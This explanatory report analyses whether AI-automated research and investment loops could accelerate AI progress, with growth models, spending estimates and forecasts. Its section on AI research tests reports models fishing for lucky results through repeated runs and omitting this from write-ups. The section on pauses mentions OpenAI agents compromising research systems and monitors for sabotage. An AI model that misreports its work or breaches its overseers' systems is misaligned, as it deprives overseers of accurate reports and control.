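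According to Brinsa, METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version would have been more informative if it had put the factor at roughly two instead of below two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these numbers, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

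METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought it looked as if the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been passed.

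METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when the company either observes such an acceleration or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede that AI had already doubled the pace of its research.

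## How could investment and faster research feed each other?

Anthropic expects its future models to speed up its research further. Two feedback loops could drive this. In the money loop, better models earn revenue and attract investment, which pays for the compute to build even better ones. In the research loop, better models do more of the research, which improves the next models even if the company gets no additional chips.

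### How the loops work

The money loop begins when a company releases a model that people will pay more to use. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). This revenue, along with money from investors who expect it to grow, pays for chips. The company uses the chips for experiments and larger training runs, which produce a better model to sell.

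A company that wins more customers has to spend more on serving them, as Axios points out, so only the money left after that can pay for experiments. The company also has to buy much of its compute before it knows how many customers it will have. If it buys too much, its margins fall, and if it buys too little, customers leave.

Investors can speed up the loop by funding laboratories before they earn the revenue. The largest laboratories' plans already cost far more than their profits could cover, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

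A laboratory that rents existing chips can complete the money loop in months. If it needs a new gigawatt data centre, construction alone takes about 2.1 years, and installing the chips and training a model add several more months.

The research loop is quicker because it doesn't depend on construction. Staff start using a new model, test more ideas with its help, and use the best ones in the next training run. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. At that pace, a company could produce about ten models in the time it takes to build one large data centre.

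Both loops depend on compute, because experiments, AI agents and customers all need it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). More efficient software helps both loops, since a company that can serve its customers with fewer chips can use the rest for research.

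Better models may also make compute more expensive. Todd estimates that an H100, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, the rent could rise towards $50 an hour, a typical American white-collar wage. Higher rents would encourage people to build data centres, but until those opened, laboratories would get less compute for their money.

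### A model of software progress

Most work on the research loop uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It's the same model as the equation for software efficiency given earlier, written here as a growth rate:

g = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software efficiency |
| g | Growth rate of A. If A triples each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10 |
| E | Research effort, which combines labour and research compute |
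| λ | How strongly growth responds to effort. A 1% rise in E raises g by λ%. It is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in A lowers g by β% |
| θ | A constant that sets the units |

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, sets β at 0.32. This means that if research effort stays the same, each doubling of software efficiency reduces its growth rate by about 20%.

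The growth rate itself therefore changes according to

growth rate of g = λ × (growth rate of E) − β × g

When progress is steady, the left side is zero and g = r × (growth rate of E), where r = λ ÷ β. Economists call r the return to research. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles software efficiency, and if r is 2, the same doubling quadruples efficiency.

Now hold staff and chips fixed, but let better software add to research effort, so that each 1% rise in A raises E by f%. E then grows at a rate of f × g, which gives

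growth rate of g = (λf − β) × g

Progress accelerates if λf is greater than β, or equivalently if r × f > 1.

Suppose that AI could do all the research and that effort depended only on the number of AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many of them, so f would be 1 and progress would accelerate if r was above 1. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If compute has a weight of 0.45, as Greenblatt assumes, and the number of chips is fixed, f is only 0.55 and r has to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. While people still do much of the work, f is even lower.

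In practice, companies keep hiring and buying chips. If this raises effort by s per year on top of what AI adds, progress settles at

g = r × s ÷ (1 − rf)

While rf is below 1, steady growth in compute therefore keeps software improving but doesn't make progress accelerate. AI assistance multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − rf). If rf is 0.5, software progress ends up twice as fast as hiring and chip purchases alone would allow, and stays at that pace. So a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic doesn't show that the research loop can sustain itself. If rf reaches 1, progress keeps accelerating.

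The money loop makes the growth of compute depend on progress too. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for the two loops together. With some simplifications, it becomes

rf + m + rwm > 1

Here m is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute (software efficiency times training compute) rises by 1%, and w is the weight of compute in research effort. The first term represents the research loop, the second represents revenue spent on larger training runs, and the third represents revenue spent on experiments. The condition assumes that the compute a company adds each year rises in proportion to its revenue.

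Suppose r is 1, f is 0.3 and w is 0.45. The research loop then contributes only 0.3 to the sum, but the sum still passes 1 if m is above 0.48. At that value of m, doubling effective compute raises revenue by about 40%. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year. If its effective compute grew 15x (5x from larger training runs and 3x from software), m is about 0.4 and the sum is about 0.9. Anthropic's revenue grew 12x in the year to the third quarter, which would put the sum at about 1.6 if its effective compute also grew 15x.

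These figures are probably too high, because revenue also grows as businesses learn to use existing models, and because Anthropic took market share from OpenAI. But they show that the two loops together could produce an acceleration that neither could produce alone.

### A constant gain and a growing gain

Suppose that hiring and chip purchases exactly offset ideas getting harder to find, so that software efficiency would triple each year without AI. If AI then makes researchers 10% more productive, research becomes about 5% faster under Greenblatt's weights, g rises from 1.10 to 1.16, and software efficiency grows about 3.2x per year.

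If the gain stays at 10%, the boost to growth fades because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth drifts back towards 3x, and software efficiency ends up about 18% higher than it would have been without AI, a lead of about eight weeks.

The outcome is very different if each year's models double the gain, from 10% to 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%. The table uses *GATE*'s value of β and shows the factor by which software efficiency grows each year. The second column shows what would happen without AI if staff and compute stopped growing.

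| Year | No AI, staff and compute fixed | Constant 10% gain | Gain doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6x | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| 2 | 2.1x | 3.1x | 3.3x |
| 3 | 1.8x | 3.1x | 3.4x |
| 4 | 1.6x | 3.1x | 3.8x |
| 5 | 1.5x | 3.0x | 4.4x |

For the first two years, the constant and growing gains are hard to tell apart, especially when measurements are as noisy as the real ones. By the end of the fifth year, the growing gain has put software about ten months ahead of where it would have been without AI. The doubling is an assumption, though it matches the annual growth in Amodei's April 2026 estimates. In a real research loop, the gain would grow faster when the models improved faster.

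### How fast is software improving?

The tripling in the example comes from the best-known estimate, which is based on language models from 2012 to 2023. Amodei guessed about 4x per year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Other estimates vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that needed the least training compute to reach a given level of capability. Other models had often reached that level already, and catching up can take much less compute than getting there first, for example by training a small model on a large model's output. By contrast, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed, so its estimate leaves out the gains from better data.

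The compute needed to run a model may be the most relevant measure for the research loop, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on an estimate of this kind, which tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

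| Quantity | Improvement per year | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | Listed by Epoch AI |
| All training compute | 10x | 2x–50x | Epoch AI's best guess |
| Training compute needed to catch up, 2023–2025 | – | 16x–60x | MIRI |
| Compute to run a model at a fixed level | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x | Used by Tadepalli |
| Training compute, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x | – | Gundlach |

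Epoch AI uses GPT-5 and Grok 4 to show how fragile estimates of software progress can be when they rest on a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240-million-fold in a year, which is absurd. Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year also has a wide range, but severalfold improvement a year fits most of the evidence.

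### How much does research effort buy?

Estimates of r are just as uncertain, and many come from older kinds of software with better records. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers five kinds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds an estimate for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

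| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | – | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
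| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Most of the ranges for r include 1. The central estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn against estimating r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. This shortcut probably overstates r substantially in chess, yet most estimates for language models rely on it.

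Counting papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which researchers developed largely for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's compute and staff. In logarithmic terms, compute spending grew by about 1.3 per year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so

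r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This measure leaves out work at universities and other companies. Including it would probably raise r, because research effort there has grown more slowly.

If compute has a weight of two-thirds and doesn't grow, f is at most one-third even when AI does all the research. Progress on fixed chips would then accelerate only if r were above 3, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below that. If software improves 10x per year, the same calculation gives an r of about 2, which is still too low. For r to reach 3, software would have to improve more than 30x per year.

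### Can extra labour make up for a lack of compute?

These calculations assume that labour and compute can partly replace each other. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

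But the largest models also grew, so a near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as each unit of compute became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of these experiments it could support, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

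If σ is 2.58 and AI does all the research, progress accelerates on fixed compute when r is above 1. If σ is near zero, it accelerates only if ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. The data include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. As a result, the number of full-size experiments never changed in their data, but the second version depends on how that number responded to prices.

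Even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on the speed-up from adding researchers may be high. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, gives an example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* where σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weights, the ceiling would be only twofold. A company could also raise the ceiling by buying more chips, which is another way the money loop can help the research loop.

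Some research takes time however many chips and researchers a company has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many steps in an experiment have to happen in order, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. The standard model has no such limit, so in that model enough researchers could improve software by any amount in ten minutes. Trammell expects tools that coordinate agents to raise the limit over time. If these tools improve too slowly, automated research could settle at a faster pace but stop accelerating.

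METR found signs of such a limit when it had current agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but roughly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts' returns fell much more slowly, with each 1% improvement costing about $2,500. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that running more agents currently adds little to the research loop.

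### Gains that appear only at large scale

The research loop also assumes that better methods work on the chips a company already has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing well-known innovations from small language models one at a time. Earlier work had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations Gundlach's team tested accounted for less than 10x at small scale, and the team estimated that other innovations accounted for less than another 10x.

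Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000x, but this is a very long extrapolation because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP. The experiments also didn't test better data or improvements made after pretraining.

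Tadepalli estimates that the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale was only 2.6x over the whole period, or about 9% per year. If research on fixed compute could deliver no more than that, the return to research would be about 0.1, and the research loop would fade quickly without the money loop.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, C) × C

where C is training compute. Once A exceeds C, better methods achieve nothing until the company trains a larger model. They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many of those there are to find.

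### Why the models disagree

Several models combine these pieces, and their results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Software gets 2.4x as efficient when cumulative research spending doubles | Money can buy whatever research needs |
| Forethought | Progress probably accelerates on fixed compute | AI does all the research, and software improves faster than research effort grows |
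| AI Futures Project | Research speeds up well beyond the automation of coding | AI gets much better at choosing what to study |
| Davidson and colleagues | Growth becomes explosive within six years | AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors |
| Tadepalli | Progress accelerates on fixed compute in 49% of simulations | How fast models get cheaper to run |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The research loop isn't yet self-sustaining | How much each gain in capability adds to research |

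*GATE* measures research effort in dollars, so money can buy researchers or chips as needed, and neither holds up progress for long. Its r of 1.25 comes from older kinds of software, and it allows for about a tenfold range in β. It starts with software efficiency growing 70% per year, slower than most recent estimates.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) leaves out money and starts when AI can do all AI research. It finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which implies an r above 1. In that case, AI systems could produce far better successors within months on the same chips. The argument is much weaker if experiments need a lot of compute, because r would then have to be two or three times as high for this to happen.

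The AI Futures Project also models AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments. Better taste means more progress from each experiment, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips. But the evidence is thinnest here, since current models often still choose research directions less well than people do. The project's near-term estimate is fairly cautious. It estimates that doubling overall progress would take a researcher uplift of about 8x, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3x.

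*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both loops. Progress in software helps other fields of research, and higher economic output pays for more research in all fields. Because of these loops, explosive growth in the paper's analysis requires little automation outside software, but it does require AI to do all the research within software.

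Tadepalli sets two requirements, neither of which assumes full automation. AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and it has to get cheaper quickly enough at the tasks it can already do. These requirements replace the standard model, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

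For new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Excluding the part due to larger training runs, the return from new tasks is 3.45, far above the required 1. The return from cheaper models is only 1.07.

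Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The 49% is also probably too high, because the model leaves out compute for experiments. Knowing how fast models get cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring the current loop. They assume r is 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the ECI each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the loop can sustain itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

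To estimate the actual gain per ECI point, they start from the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview and assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no gain in early 2025. They spread the 4x over 16 points, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They think even this is too high because the 4x is probably exaggerated. Allowing for research compute with Greenblatt's weights lowers the estimate to about 5%.

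These figures imply an rf of about 0.3 to 0.6. At those values, AI assistance would eventually make software progress 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as hiring and chip purchases alone would, which is a large effect but not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

A different estimate of software progress could reverse this result. If software improves 10x per year instead of 3x, and research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per ECI point. The research loop would then be self-sustaining at a gain of 9% per point, but not at 5%. The gain per point is also probably rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

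## What could slow the spending or the feedback?

AI investment can keep growing only while customers and investors pay for it and suppliers build fast enough. Even with plenty of chips, research could slow if AI models are poor at choosing what to study, or if companies or governments decide to restrict it.

### Money

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Spending by the biggest builders has been growing by about 70% a year. If the total grows at that rate and world output, roughly $120 trillion, grows by 5% a year in money terms, AI's share rises by a factor of about 1.62 each year (1.7 ÷ 1.05). The time it takes to reach a given share is then

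years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln 1.62

| Share of world output | Years after 2026 | Capital expenditure that year | AI revenue needed that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | $2.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 5% | 3.7 | $7.2 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 10% | 5.2 | $15 trillion | $8 trillion |

The last column assumes, as before, that 65% of the money buys equipment lasting six years and the rest pays for buildings lasting 20. When spending grows this fast, most of the equipment in use is recent, and depreciation comes to about 29% of the current year's spending. Running costs add about 6%, and a 10% annual return on the money tied up adds about 17%. Revenue therefore has to be roughly half of capital expenditure to cover these costs, which exclude researchers' pay.

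OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $110 billion a year at their latest reported rates. If that tripled every year, as OpenAI's revenue recently did, they would be bringing in about $800 billion a year when spending reached 2% of world output. That is less than the $1.4 trillion needed, though other companies earn money from AI too. At the same growth rate, the two companies' revenue would be more than enough by the time spending reached 5%.

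The spending could pay for itself if revenue kept tripling, but tripling gets harder as the sums grow. If about half of world output goes to workers, $3.8 trillion would be around 5% of all pay worldwide. Within four years, AI would have to do a noticeable part of the world's paid work or create as much value in some other way.

Capital expenditure already takes up most of the builders' operating profits, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) and the chip analyst Dylan Patel expect more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade, and ask whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

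Spending from 2026 to 2030 would still total about $10.3 trillion if it grew by 37% a year instead of 70%. Fitzgerald expects 37% growth for the four big builders in 2027. At that rate, spending would reach 5% of world output in about 2033 instead of 2030.

If spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still increase. Suppose the world's compute tripled in one year, and builders spent the same amount the next year on chips that provide 49% more compute per dollar. If few old chips were retired, total compute would double that year and grow by about 1.7x the year after. Compute growth would slow over several years, so the research loop would have time to take over from spending growth, if it can.

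### Power, memory and construction

Extra money takes time to turn into extra compute. A company that orders a gigawatt data centre now probably can't train anything in it until 2029.

OpenAI forecast internally that its capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the plan requires building ten more in two years, at a cost of about $380 billion. Epoch AI points out that even then, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, slower than the 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. Better chips would make up at least part of the difference.

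A constant draw of 12 gigawatts would use about 105 terawatt-hours a year, between 2% and 3% of American electricity generation. A large economy can produce that much extra power. Delivering a gigawatt to one site is harder because it usually requires new substations and transmission lines, which can take years to approve and build. Developers can start sooner if they generate power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

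AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and TSMC does much of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. If memory or packaging runs short, chipmakers can't finish more chips even if they make more processors, and buyers bid up the price. If spending rose by 70% but shortages raised prices by 20%, buyers would get only 42% more equipment.

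Some of this was already happening in 2026. Chip rents rose, Microsoft paid more for memory and cut its spending forecast because of late deliveries, and Anthropic made a loss after renting $5 billion of compute at short notice. So far, shortages have made growth more expensive but haven't stopped it. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, and high prices give suppliers a reason to expand.

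### A larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. The five leading laboratories together had 38% at the end of 2025. If all five grew that fast, they would use every AI chip in the world by 2029.

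Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid other users. They won't get every chip, since other users will pay to keep some.

Once a laboratory can't increase its share of the world's compute, its own compute can grow only as fast as the total. At first, it might grow 3x a year instead of 4x. Under Greenblatt's weights, the growth in research compute would then multiply research input by 1.64 each year instead of 1.87, a noticeable slowdown but far from a halt.

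If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year (4 ÷ 1.49) to keep compute growing 4x a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would rise to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Companies can run out of compute to reallocate in the same way. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Reinforcement learning once used only a small fraction of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large fraction, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. The author expected this to slow progress in 2026 or 2027, with METR's time horizon again doubling every seven months instead of every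 three and a half.

The slowdown hadn't shown up at Anthropic by October 2026, when its models were still improving about twice as fast as before. But the prediction also covers 2027, and companies can make this kind of one-off shift only while they have compute left to move.

### Longer training runs

Companies have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Suppose a company wants a model finished by a certain date. If it starts training early, it gets more computing time, but it commits itself to chips and methods that will be out of date by the end. If T is the length of the run in years and g is the combined growth rate of hardware and software, the effective size of the run is proportional to

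T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is 1 ÷ g years, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that hardware gets 1.35x better for its price each year. Adding the natural logarithms of these numbers gives a g of about 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

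The limit is soft, since by the same formula a one-year run is effectively only 6% smaller than the best one, though an 18-month run is 30% smaller. The best length also gets shorter as software improves faster. At 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all training compute, it falls to about 4.6 months. A strong research loop would therefore make companies prefer shorter runs.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. Companies could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several data centres. But that takes more chips, which companies also need for experiments and for serving customers.

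### Can models do the research themselves?

Chips are of little use without good ideas to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can supply those ideas. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

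Neither came close to the target. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. A researcher would have to check work like this carefully, which would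 use up some of the time the agent saved.

Implementing a known idea was also difficult. Epoch AI tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still didn't match SDPO's performance. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each paper, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, explains that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check, while real research involves much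 more.

Together, these tests cover only three research questions. The standard was high, because SDPO was a successful invention and the many failed attempts to invent something better rarely get published. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short of SDPO. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

The results are still good evidence that AI couldn't replace Anthropic's or OpenAI's researchers in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how much it can speed them up. Someone who already has good ideas can let an agent with poor judgement do all the engineering, then check its results. Poor judgement is therefore a bigger obstacle to full automation than to the kind of doubling METR found at Anthropic.

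### METR's search for bottlenecks

Mowshowitz reports that METR looked for obstacles inside Anthropic and observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that this finding covers the next 12 months and that METR wasn't confident in it. Anthropic cut material about several specific bottlenecks from METR's report, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or which obstacles it nearly counted as bottlenecks.

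Some of the limits would also take more than a year to matter. Even if METR is right, investors could lose patience in 2028, or the leading laboratories could run short of chips to take from other users in 2029.

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. But the findings don't test a more moderate view that Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. If the cap were fivefold, a company could double its pace without much sign of the cap. The evidence against the extreme view would be weaker if Anthropic had increased its research compute unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects.

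A more immediate obstacle may be that ideas are getting harder to find. Cotra points out that AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep the pace from falling back. In the growth model, suppose software efficiency used to triple each year, the return to research is 1, and AI has doubled the pace of research. To maintain that pace, AI has to triple research effort every year, on top of the growth from the usual hiring and chip purchases. If all of that extra effort has to come from labour, which has a weight of 0.55, researcher uplift must grow about 7x a year (3^(1/0.55)). With a return to research of 2, it would have to grow only 2.7x a year.

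Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x in April 2026 and 12x in October, a growth rate of 9x a year. Both figures are probably too high, but if staff exaggerated by the same factor each time, the growth rate is still correct. But the two polls may have asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence that the uplift is growing fast enough.

### Pauses

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised its research systems and a separate finding suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards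 on smaller runs.

The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI now runs automated monitors that look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and sabotage, and estimates that they use about 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor. If a company monitored all its research compute at that rate and bought no extra chips, it would have 17% less compute for research. Under Greenblatt's weights, research would be about 8% slower. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because not all research compute needs monitoring.

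When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its reinforcement learning projects moved most of the freed chips to other models within a week. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra models had been using about a quarter of these projects' chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" and that a company will find other uses for it when it adds new controls.

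The restrictions did delay work on OpenAI's strongest model, and experiments on weaker models may teach researchers less about it. But some of what they learn will carry over to the next model. A rule that restricts particular models will therefore slow research less than the idle time on those models suggests, while a limit on total research compute would be harder to get around. Tadepalli favours restricting research compute for a different reason: it may account for much of Anthropic's acceleration.

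A single week at one company is a small sample, and people may find fewer useful things to do with the chips if a restriction lasts for months. A long pause by one company would also let its competitors catch up, unless they agreed to slow down too.

### Forecasts

The main question for forecasters is whether AI will automate its own research before compute growth slows. According to *METR Time Horizons*, continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so if companies haven't built human-level AI by then, compute growth will probably slow sharply and progress will depend on gradual improvements to models and chips. The paper's median date was still only three years away, because AI had been improving so fast.

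Epoch AI took a similar view of compute in May 2026. It expects the leading laboratories either to slow their growth or to dominate the industry within a few years. But it sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because chips will keep improving and companies can still do research with the compute they have.

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answers were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The medians were 20.5% and 18% when the groups were asked to suppose that AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute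 was unlikely to accelerate much.

By November 2026, several forecasters expected automation to come first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of METR's work at Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate would affect theirs too.

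Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how fast AI has improved in areas where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. The forecast assumes that these skills carry over to AI research. Some of that research has results that are just as easy to check, such as whether a model trains faster, but Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that AI still has trouble with the rest.

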